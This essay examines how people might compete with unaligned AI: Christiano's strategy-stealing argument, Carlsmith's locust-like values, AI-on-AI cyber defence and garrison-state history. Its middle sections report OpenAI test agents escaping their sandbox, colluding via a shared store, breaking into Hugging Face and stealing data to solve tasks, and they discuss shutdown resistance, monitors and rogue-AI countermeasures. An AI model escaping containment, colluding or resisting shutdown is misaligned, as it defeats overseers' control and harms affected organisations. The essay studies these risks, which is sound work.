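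Such threats are easier to make because humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, which would not hurt it directly. Christiano notes that humans might have the advantage instead, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure that may be easier to damage than the ecosystems people rely on.

Even without threats, people want things besides influence, and use some of their resources to get them. Suppose the AI puts all of its 1% of resources into gaining influence, while people put in only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then supplies 1 unit out of 10.9 and might end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss and suggests that the majority might win some of it back, for example by taxing savers.

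Scruples about means are harder to deal with. An agent without them could gain an advantage, and Christiano thinks that strong scruples would probably make the assumption fail unless the majority could agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. The computer engineer Wei Dai added that an unaligned AI's best strategy might involve running large numbers of computer processes that suffer, or that it might deliberately choose such a strategy because people would refuse to copy it. Christiano was not sure that such a deliberate choice was possible. In cases like these, a party can keep its goals and restraints but lose ground, or it can give up the restraints. Kennan worried about this kind of choice, and the symmetry argument does not show how to avoid it.

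To illustrate how goals can change, Christiano imagines a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future. The noble can build up an estate as well as anyone, but the heirs will spend it on what they want. This is not a problem for a noble who believes that later generations will be wiser and should decide for themselves. Christiano is fairly relaxed about this kind of drift. Every generation has its values because earlier generations gave way, so he is inclined to give way to the next one. He also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within sixty years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional. He was more uneasy about stranger changes, such as those that might follow from genetic engineering.

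Persuasion could change goals much faster. If an aligned AI works for whatever its user wants, a rival can redirect it by changing the user's mind, without defeating the AI or killing the user. That could be easier if machines are good at persuasion, which experiments have tried to measure. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano doubts that they would accept so much isolation. Some goals may also be easier to promote than others. He gives the example of a world where it is easier to persuade people to make the universe as complex as possible than to pursue anything subtler. People with subtler values could not copy that campaign, because it works only for the simpler message.

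Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough for people to act as if it were, and then look at the risk from each failure separately. Twenty-three readers estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough to act on. Their median estimate was 28%, and only four went above 50%. They were a small, self-selected group, but they knew the argument well, and most thought the failures mattered more than Christiano did.

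### Strategies that people don't understand

Wei Dai pressed a different objection in the comments. People may be unable to observe or understand an unaligned AI's long-term strategy, in which case they can't copy it. Christiano replied that the people's own AI system would find an equally good strategy by using whatever procedure the rival had used. He wasn't imagining that anyone would watch the rival and imitate it.

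Wei Dai doubted that the procedure would work for an AI system that serves people, because such a system has no definite final goal of its own to plan towards, as the rival does. He asked whether people would instead tell it to find a strategy that helped with many different long-term goals, and to follow it until further notice. Christiano accepted this as a minimum. The system would try to do what was good for its user, and it should do at least as well as this strategy even if it understood nothing about the user.

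Christiano wanted to build AI systems that are "corrigible", which roughly means that they keep people informed and in control and let people correct them. Wei Dai also objected that this conflicts with winning, because people often fail to notice what is valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. An AI system that defers to these mistakes will fall behind one that has nobody to defer to.

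Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. He would know in the abstract that his opponent was getting better positions, but knowing this wouldn't help him find better moves. He could only hand every decision to a program of his own that played to win.

Christiano answered that deferring to people need not mean following their bad ideas about methods. He had in mind instructions more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than "start a car company". If a user expects what rivals are gathering to be more useful, the system should gather the same things by the user's own standards. He said that the preferences that count are those people would have after careful thought, which may differ from what they say at the time.

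Wei Dai then asked what would happen if the system decided that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, while the actual user was trying to switch it off. Christiano granted that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even where they would not choose it on reflection. He also agreed that the system must first be trying to do the right thing, and thought people were most likely to fail at this. The exchange ended there because Christiano was short of time, and neither had persuaded the other.

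Christiano has a good answer to the point about copying: people can use a strategy they don't understand if they trust the system that found it. Wei Dai's point about mistakes is harder to answer, because it concerns what people would give up by trusting the system. Suppose the town had an AI system as capable as its opponent, and the system advised the council to buy a strip of marsh for twice its apparent value. If nobody could follow the reasons, the council could refuse and perhaps lose the one plot that mattered, or it could agree without knowing why. If it always agreed, the town might keep its land, but the system would be making the council's decisions.

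Copying a rival's strategy seems safest for people whose goals don't include making the decisions themselves. Residents who want only clean water and low taxes could accept every recommendation from an AI system and lose nothing they care about. But residents who want to decide their town's affairs give up part of that goal each time they hand over a decision, even to a system that serves them faithfully.

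### When some values have a built-in advantage

Carlsmith asks what could still go wrong if people had solved alignment. He starts from the worry that power wins contests and that power is different from goodness, by which he loosely means consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Intense enough competition might reduce all of these to whatever helps a competitor win, as a demanding employer might cut holidays to whatever keeps the staff productive. He assumes that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with advanced AI, and asks whether human values could still compete.

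Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two kinds of contest. In the first kind, everyone ends up worse off than they needed to be. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, and two civilisations racing to settle the universe would both prefer to burn less of it on the way. The sides in Hirshleifer's model were in the same position. Since nobody wants these results, the parties can avoid them by coordinating, if they can make promises the others believe. Carlsmith admits this is difficult, but hopes better technology will help.

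The strategy-stealing assumption fails when some parties do better because of what they value. Carlsmith's main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. Suppose an agent can burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. For an AI that wants paperclips, this would be a major loss, because it could have made that material into paperclips. The locust-like agent loses nothing it values by burning the galaxy, so it does so and reaches the next one first.

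A paperclip maximiser and a utilitarian could agree that neither will burn galaxies. A locust-like agent wants to burn them, so it has no reason to agree. It also has no reason to accept arms control if it enjoys having weapons. Carlsmith says that cooperating with such an agent in the hope that it will reciprocate is pointless, because nothing the other side does will change how it behaves.

In Fearon's example of two sides dividing $100, war was worth $30 to each side, so a deal could give people between $30 and $70. Suppose the rival likes the destruction, so that war brings it a $10 benefit instead of a $20 cost. War is then worth $60 to the rival, and people can get at most $40 without fighting. If the benefit is more than $20, the rival will insist on more than $70. That leaves people less than the $30 that war is worth to them, so no deal is possible.

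The example also suggests a range between ordinary rivals and pure locusts, with people getting worse terms towards the locust end. Carlsmith takes a similar view in *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview with Forethought. He says he dislikes his own term, "locust", because it makes these agents sound like pests and enemies, when many agents might value power or speed for its own sake to some degree. He would like agreements to include them wherever possible. People might themselves move towards the locust end during a long contest if they came to value whatever helped them win as an end in itself.

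Carlsmith lists several other advantages that a rival's values might give it. The rival might be willing to lie, cheat and steal. It might not care if its successors have different values, and so save the effort of keeping them loyal. It might use a political system that people would find intolerable. The success of liberal societies does not reassure him, because about a hundred years of evidence covers only a few of the possible systems.

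A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that such differences could favour either side, since a rival with bad values might have awkward constraints too. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted that choosing the rival's values himself was a bit of a cheat. For any set of values, someone can invent an opponent that would beat it, but that opponent may never exist. He still worried that scruples could be a disadvantage in general, because competing successfully might require anyone to be very ruthless.

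### The case for constraining competition

If people can neither copy such an agent nor make a deal with it, Carlsmith thinks they would have to stop it from coming into existence or from becoming strong enough to matter. This might mean forbidding anyone to create agents with those values, and it might also mean limiting space settlement, reproduction, new technology or military buildup.

He finds this frightening, and compares it to Cronus, the god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who favour more control tend to imagine their preferred version, and may get a much worse one. Besides the political harm of giving anyone so much power, a world that suppressed competition could stop learning and experimenting, much as guilds and monopolies do when they keep newcomers out. The limits might also fail, because they would have to survive new inventions,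 internal conflicts and changes in their enforcers' values.

Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. In the Forethought interview, he suggests that if no agents with such values have much power yet, everyone else might be able to agree not to create them. Early on, the second kind of contest could therefore still have the same solution as the first. Once such an agent had become powerful, people would need its agreement too.

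The limits would also have to cover every serious competitor. A questioner pointed out that a civilisation that had restrained itself might one day meet aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that it would then probably lose, but guessed that life is too rare for any aliens to be close enough to meet. The problem is more serious on Earth, where rival states are certain to exist. A country that limited its own AI systems would be betting that others would do the same.

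### How bad unconstrained competition would be

The case for such drastic limits is weaker if locust-like agents would not win much. A party that can easily defend what it has doesn't need to match an aggressive neighbour. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so put the expected loss from leaving such agents alone at roughly 20% of the value of the future. The same commenter still wanted precautions while nobody knew which side had the advantage, and named two other dangers. Agents with few resources might be able to set off a physical process that destroyed everything, and a race to launch the first space probes would put anyone who paused to think at a disadvantage.

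Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win in space. Even if they are right, the distances between galaxies don't protect parties who share a planet. The port system can buy the field next to the town hall, and the town can't put that kind of distance between them.

A world run by locust-like agents might also keep some of what people value. To consume the universe, these agents would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be extremely intelligent. If any sufficiently intelligent mind that can model itself is conscious, such a world would contain a lot of consciousness. Carlsmith leaves open whether such minds would be conscious, and he is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He thinks completely unconstrained competition could plausibly be very bad, which is enough reason not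 to risk it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic. In his keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop (2025), he argues that competition produced human values. Groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, along with the anger that makes people punish cheats. AI systems competing with each other might develop something similar for the same reasons. Contrary to Waltz's claim, competition also does not always make competitors the same. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet there are many kinds, partly because when one species becomes too common, others benefit from specialising against it.

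Millidge sets out conditions for this kind of cooperation to develop, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who has cheated. A much weaker party does not meet the first condition. He observes that coalitions may still restrain an agent that is stronger than any other but not stronger than all the others together. But people would need something to offer the coalition. Readers of the talk objected that AI systems might cooperate closely with one another and leave humans out, and one pointed to how people have treated other species. Another noted that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

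Even if competition created human values, it might not preserve them. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith imagines a process in which small fish give rise to middle-sized fish, which could then create big fish that would eat them. The middle-sized fish have good reason both to be glad the process produced them and to stop it before it produces the big fish.

### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

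Christiano ends his post by saying that a large majority doesn't really need to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. This avoids many of the failures on his list. People who would never release a plague can still raid the laboratory of someone who is making one, and a majority that refuses to lie can still punish fraud. Ordinary law works this way. Police officers can catch burglars without committing burglary, although they need powers that other people lack.

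For the town, this might mean joining with its neighbours to pass a regional law capping how much land one owner can hold. The towns would not have to value land as well as the system does, or answer its offers within seconds. They would still need to enforce the law against an opponent that is very good at finding loopholes.

This approach depends on the majority noticing in time. An unaligned AI with 1% of the resources has a strong reason to hide its actions, and if it can win with a single surprise attack, learning afterwards how the attack worked won't help the majority. Copying has the same weakness, since a strategy of striking first is useless to whoever moves second. A majority that wanted to rely on its greater resources would therefore have to devote much of its effort to detection.

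The side copying its rival's strategy would have to hold a majority of the resources. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized Paul Christiano's post "The strategy-stealing assumption", agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting among themselves would probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how they would get into that position. He usually worried about futures in which people failed to solve alignment but deployed AI systems anyway, and he expected unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources in those futures. But he could imagine the 99% case arising if people had mostly solved alignment and someone then created a few unaligned systems by accident or out of malice.

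## Using AI systems against AI systems

People who want to stop a rival AI system, or copy its strategy, would probably need AI systems of their own. People propose this change of method more often than any other, and by 2026 it was already common in computer security. Defenders there have faced real AI attackers, so their experience gives some idea of what people hand over to their own AI systems in such a contest, and whether they could take it back.

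### Speed, scale and too few people

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They left more than 17,000 recorded events in about four days. A person judging each event as it happened would have had about twenty seconds for each, day and night. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers and rogue agents are now faster than defenders who rely on people alone.

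OpenAI, which owned the agents, warns in its technical report on the break-in that groups of agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when people assess them one at a time. It calls for defenders to use more AI, including agents that continually attack the defenders' own networks to find gaps.

There are also too few skilled people. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used its models for six months to look for security flaws in important software. The models found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had been able to check only about 6,000.

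Many of those who recommend AI defences also sell them. Bomey and Sabin's examples include Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the chipmaker Nvidia, and an analyst they quote points out that every security agent running beside an ordinary one adds to demand for computing. In Hirshleifer's terms, a larger share of resources then goes into the conflict. Small organisations, such as a town with one computer technician, may struggle to keep up, since even some security teams are already overwhelmed by the choice of what to buy.

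### What people hand over at each stage

Defending a network involves noticing an attack, working out what happened, choosing a response and carrying it out. The town from the earlier example could use an AI system for any of these stages.

| Stage | What the town's AI system does | What people hand over | Where people can still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks a few alerts out of thousands | Deciding what deserves attention | Staff read a random sample of the alerts it dismissed |
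| Diagnosis | Explains who did what, and how | The account of events behind every later decision | Outside experts or a different system check the account |
| Choice of response | Compares options and recommends one | Deciding which options anyone considers | The council rejects the advice or asks for other options |
| Action | Locks accounts, installs repairs, disconnects machines | Timing, and direct control of the network | Staff approve certain actions first and can switch the system off |

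Being able to refuse at a later stage is less useful if people have handed the earlier stages to an AI system. An official may have the power to veto a shutdown but know only what the system has reported. If the system dismissed the one alert that mattered, the official never gets to decide.

The town could let the system take only some actions without approval. Locking an account for an hour is easy to undo, so the system might do that immediately, but it would need a person's approval to disconnect the waterworks. But an opponent who knew this rule could concentrate on attacks that only the slower, human-approved responses would stop.

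### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, describes the Hugging Face break-in as the first publicly documented fully autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out, took control of some of Hugging Face's machines and copied private data while looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198. This fits earlier experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, in which models took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route was blocked.

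Hugging Face used AI at the first two stages. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts with helping to reveal the attack. But the alarm came late because the company did not give alerts from several security tools enough priority or connect them while the attack was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

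Hugging Face diagnosed the attack by running AI agents over its full record. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. The first models the company tried were no help, because their providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests that contained attack code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials from leaving the company.

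Clausewitz's point that a restraint only one side observes is a handicap applies here. The attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards, while the safeguards on the defenders' first tools stopped those tools from working. Hugging Face switched tools without giving up any of its scruples. It told the providers about the problem but said it was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

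People at Hugging Face chose the response, and its most drastic part needed little AI. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's review of the incident, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered test code that investigators could not tell apart from malicious software. Rebuilding removes an intruder's tools even when nobody knows which files they are.

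Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake passwords and fake machines, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. A decoy wastes the attacker's time and gives defenders a clear warning when something touches it. Like the ring strategy in Go, it exploits a weakness in the opponent and does not require defenders to be as fast as the attacker. Decoys require deception, but a town could set traps for intruders without lying to its residents.

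OpenAI's own experience is less encouraging about human control. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced the activity to the security test and found that agents were using a shared software store to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the store, and took it offline. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet again.

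People had a warning at each of the two points where they could have refused, but they seem to have misunderstood what they were seeing. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for its response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Lee and the Cloud Security Alliance both want organisations to have an emergency shutdown ready. That would make refusing faster, but the person responsible for using it would still have to recognise the danger.

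In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review an agent's riskier actions before they happen, then either ask the user or block them. This might have helped, but it was not running during the tests. When OpenAI later tried it on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions. This gives people a better chance of refusing at the right moment, but they would be relying on another AI system to identify that moment.

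### A network with nobody defending it

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of AI attackers on a simulated company network where nobody responded to the attacks. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took it over in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, failed every time.

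Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. The median run cost $168, less than many security specialists charge for a day, so an attacker could afford to try this against many towns.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more initial access than intended. The network also had no active defenders. The result therefore supports the claim that good security settings are no longer enough by themselves, but it can't show how much difference an AI defender would make. To measure that, the institute would have to run the same attacks against a network defended by people, and again against one defended by people and AI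 systems together.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI systems can also find flaws before an attack, so that people can repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for this purpose. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the results.

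The ledger shows far more flaws found than fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had appeared since September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine), reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about another 4,866 flaws besides the 217. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, which is a fairer measure than the 0.6% of all findings.

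Even 4% may be too low for the whole project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it only partly correct. The ledger covers open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco found in their own products and quietly fixed. But some findings are less useful than they look. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not consider them security flaws.

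There is still a shortage of people on any of these counts. AI has sped up the search much more than the checking and repair that follow it, which puts organisations under pressure to let AI systems write and install repairs before anyone reviews them.

Organisations that rush to patch software to keep pace with AI risk disrupting their own systems. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that patching can itself cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to this kind of patching. There was no evidence that the outages were connected, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. Hurried patching is therefore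 clearly linked to only one of the outages, though it may have contributed to the others.

### Options of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined what governments could do about an AI system that had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. He chose extreme measures that one country could in principle take alone and at short notice.

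*How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article about the paper, lists these options roughly in order of the damage they would do to everyone else, starting with the AI option. This might involve "digital vermin", self-modifying programs that spread through networks to interfere with the rogue system. These programs would occupy computers that people also need, and might be hard to remove afterwards. The rogue system might also use them to its own advantage, according to 112.ua's retelling of the article, also titled *How to kill a rogue AI*.

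Shutting down the internet would mean interfering with the systems that pass traffic between networks. People would lose most of their communications, along with the payments, deliveries and hospital records that depend on them. The shutdown might not be possible, because the internet has many cables and built-in redundancy.

The electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics over a wide area. In 1962, an American hydrogen bomb exploded about 250 miles above the Pacific and damaged street lighting in Hawaii. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would probably also disable power grids, and with them water pumps and hospital equipment. A pulse above the town from the earlier example might destroy the system running its grid, but it would also destroy the grid.

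The AI option looks mildest partly because it was ranked on the assumption that the new programs do what their makers want. The other two options would do enormous harm but don't require trusting a second AI system. A government choosing among the three would have to weigh that foreseeable harm against harm from the new programs that it might not be able to foresee.

A defender would also need to know who was attacking it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to work out who was responsible. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

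### Whether the ally wants what its users want

The main objection to using AI against AI is that it works only if the AI ally shares its users' goals. A town that cannot trust the port's AI system, for example, has to explain why it trusts its own. Christiano thought the most important reason people might be unable to copy a rival's strategy was a failure to align capable AI.

The defender's goals could go wrong without any hostility. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that people never state a goal completely. This rarely matters between people, because they understand the context and usually act in good faith. He gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things but learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. He also retells the legend of the golem of Prague,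 a clay statue that guards the residents of a ghetto "past all reason" until they work out how to turn it off.

The Hugging Face incident gives this worry some support. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, both qualities a defender would want. When agents met tasks they could not solve, persistence led them outside the limits of the test. A defending agent given the impossible task of making a network completely safe might do something similar, such as locking residents out of the town's records.

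Another risk is that the agents will cooperate. OpenAI's agents were working on separate tasks but began sharing tools and stolen credentials after finding one another's notes. If the town's defender and its opponent came from the same developer, the council could not assume they would stay on opposite sides. It would be safer to get the defender from a different developer, as Hugging Face did by accident when it turned to GLM-5.2.

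OpenAI also repeated the security test with the instructions and software that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, the model broke into systems outside its task at less than 1% of the earlier rate. A model that is dangerous in one setting can therefore behave much better in another, though a very capable opponent would try to push it out of the safer setting.

### When institutions no longer need people

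Even a perfectly loyal AI ally could leave people worse off if they kept depending on it after the contest. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest argument for this worry. It does not assume a power-seeking AI system or a sudden takeover.

The argument starts from two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, buying and complaining. These institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and create ideas. A government that mistreats its citizens too badly loses revenue and soldiers, so it has a reason to look after them even when elections are weak.

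AI systems could remove the need for people's work by doing it better or more cheaply. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, would have less reason to care whether its citizens were represented. Citizens would also find it harder to control the state deliberately, because they would have less to withhold. The strikes and refusals that Stephan and Chenoweth studied work only against rulers who need people's cooperation.

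Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments to hand decisions over to AI. Those that keep people involved will tend to lose to those that don't, so each handover can make sense for the organization making it. Problems in one area can also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for governments to correct them.

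A contest with an AI system would add to this pressure, because being slow would mean losing. Suppose the town wins with the help of AI systems that guard its network, negotiate its contracts and plan its budget. The council would still face elections, but it would need much less from residents than before. It might keep consulting them, but only out of principle or habit.

### Narrow tools that people can replace

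The reply is that people can use narrow tools instead of an ally with goals of its own. Each tool has one job and limited access, and people can replace any that performs badly. One program sorts alerts and another drafts repairs, while people decide what the town should protect. This resembles Heylighen's view that language models take their goals from the people who prompt them.

Hugging Face switched models in the middle of an emergency, which is good evidence that people can replace such tools. Downloadable models have also been getting closer to the best commercial ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts them about four months behind on security tasks, while AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI warns that this may not hold for the larger jumps in ability since then. A few months can matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was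 testing in July, never took over the simulated network, while its successors always did. A defender who fell back on an older tool might avoid being locked in to one supplier but lose to the attacker.

The reply also answers only part of the objection. Being able to replace one AI system with another protects the town from a disloyal or overpriced ally, but it does not make the town need its residents again. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that every tool was narrow, loyal and easy to replace, and still expect the institutions using them to gradually stop serving people's interests.

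An organisation could help decide between the two views by turning off its AI tools for a week and seeing what stopped working. It would not depend on any one supplier if it could carry on with different AI tools, or on AI at all if people could do the work alone. Hugging Face did carry on with different tools, but it probably could not have managed with people alone, since noze reports that reconstructing the attack by hand was impractical.

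Another test is whether people still exercise judgment when they approve what a system recommends. A council could have an outsider slip mistakes into the recommendations and count how many the staff caught. If the staff caught fewer each year while approving just as quickly, their right to refuse would be mostly a formality.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing towns that automated more of their work with similar towns that automated less, to see how each responded when residents wanted a change of policy. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that the more automated towns would gradually become less responsive, even if residents kept the vote and could replace every tool. If those towns stayed as responsive as the others, including years after the threat had passed, the case for narrow tools would be much stronger.

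Computer security in 2026 can't yet provide this comparison because the work still depends on people. Anthropic needs staff to check its models' findings, and software projects need maintainers to make the repairs. These people can still refuse to do the work, but the backlog gives everyone around them a reason to try to do without them.

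## Organising for the contest: central command, secrecy and emergency powers

Relying on AI systems moves decisions away from people, and a severe threat can also move them from many people to a few. A town council is slow and meets in public, so residents under threat might gladly let one manager act quickly and in secret, but they would need a way to restore the council's power afterwards.

### Rule by specialists on violence

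In *The Garrison State*, the political scientist Lasswell (1941) described a future in which soldiers, or "specialists on violence", would replace businessmen as the most powerful group in society. He argued that because air raids put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, a country at war becomes a single enterprise whose rulers judge everything by what it adds to fighting strength. Officers who wanted to run such a country would have to learn management and public relations, so he expected them to be very different from the generals of the past.

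In a full garrison state, the rulers choose their own successors. They replace elections with plebiscites in which people can only show approval, and legislatures with assemblies that meet briefly to ratify the rulers' decisions, but they keep talking about democracy. They also rely on war scares, because frightened people will accept a lower standard of living. Scares that never lead to war eventually stop working, and Lasswell thought the rulers would then want some real bloodshed.

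He called this outcome probable but not inevitable. Great powers had often given their armed forces enormous authority in emergencies, but that authority lacked the permanence and public acceptance of a garrison state. By this standard, the town's emergency manager becomes a garrison ruler only when residents stop expecting the council to return to power.

In a contest with an AI system, the specialists would probably be the engineers and security officials who understood the opponent. Residents would have little way of checking what even honest specialists said about the danger, and the specialists' importance would depend on the danger continuing. Secrecy makes checking harder still. Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president in April 1945, although Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years.

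### How preparing for war built states

Lasswell was writing about the future, but Tilly (1982), in *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime*, argued that preparing for war had built the modern European state. Rulers needed money, men and food to fight off rivals. To collect these, they set up tax offices, courts and police forces, and disarmed or bought off the local lords who opposed them. These organisations became national states, which the rulers had not set out to create.

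Wartime taxes also tended to last. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Tilly describes a ratchet in which wartime spending sets a new floor for peacetime spending. He also compares governments to protection rackets, because they charge people for protection from dangers that they often provoke themselves.

The size of the apparatus depended partly on how hard it was to raise the money. Prussia had few resources, and building an army that could match those of its larger neighbours militarised much of German social life. England had plenty of trade to tax, so it managed with a fairly small tax administration. The weaker party in a contest is more likely to be in Prussia's position.

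Tilly also thought that preparing for war could restrain rulers. They needed money and cooperation from their subjects, and bargaining for these made them answerable to courts and assemblies. States that later got their weapons and training from abroad had less need to bargain at home, and their armies often overshadowed every other organisation. If a town bought its defence from an AI company, its residents might lose similar leverage over their manager.

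Tilly warned that his argument rested on thin evidence. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) later tested part of it on data from early modern Europe and found support for the claim that war drove the territorial growth of states. The paper didn't test whether wartime powers outlast wars, which matters more for the town.

### Why the United States stayed comparatively limited

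*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) examines why four decades of Cold War did not turn the United States into a garrison state, as might be expected if preparing for war builds strong states. Friedberg studied how the government obtained money, recruits, weapons, military research and industrial support between 1945 and about 1961. In each area, the main alternatives to what the country adopted would have required a more powerful central state. These alternatives included central planning and public production of weapons, according to the Claremont Review of Books.

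Friedberg puts most weight on institutions and ideas. The separation of powers obstructed anyone who wanted stronger central control, and many Americans, including some of the highest officials, sincerely believed in limiting the state. Some opponents of central power, such as the southern racists who defended "states' rights", had worse motives. Friedberg also thinks that if the most determined opponents had got their way, the country would not have kept up its military strength or helped its allies, and the results could have been catastrophic.

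Another explanation is that nuclear weapons allowed even a weak government to have a formidable military. Friedberg replies that several more demanding strategies would also have made sense in a nuclear age and had powerful supporters. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but responded very differently.

The historian Michael Hogan judges the outcome less favourably. According to the Claremont review, he accepts that it could have been much worse, but points to military influence in civilian affairs, an increasingly imperial presidency and lasting budget deficits. His and Friedberg's comparisons partly differ. Friedberg agrees that the state grew, but compares it with what many influential people thought it would have to become.

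Friedberg believes this restraint helped the United States win, because it kept the economy dynamic and voters willing to continue. That is encouraging for a party that hopes to resist without changing much. But the United States was richer than its rival, so it could do without some of the resources a stronger central government would have extracted, and a weaker party may not be able to do the same.

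Fear of a garrison state can also be a reason to act early. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* describes how supporters of American intervention in the world wars argued that a German conquest of Europe would force the United States to stay armed permanently. People who want to restrict AI could similarly argue that modest powers now would make drastic ones unnecessary later.

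### What Japan and China copied

Nineteenth-century Japan and China are closer examples of a weaker party, since both faced Western powers with much better weapons. They made very different choices about what to copy from those powers.

| | Meiji Japan | Qing China |
|---|---|---|
| What reformers copied | Military organisation, weapons, law, schools and administration | At first, mainly military methods and arms production |
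| What they meant to preserve | Independence and imperial rule | The dynasty and Confucian government |
| What happened to that aim | Japan stayed independent until its defeat in 1945, but the military came to dominate its government | The dynasty fell in 1911 |

The samurai who overthrew Japan's old government in 1868 had rallied to the slogan "Revere the Emperor, drive out the barbarians!", meaning Westerners. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) describes how, once in power, they copied the West, modelling the army on France's, the navy on Britain's and conscription on Germany's. They also abolished the feudal domains and cut the payments that supported their own class. By 1877 the new conscript army had put down a samurai rebellion.

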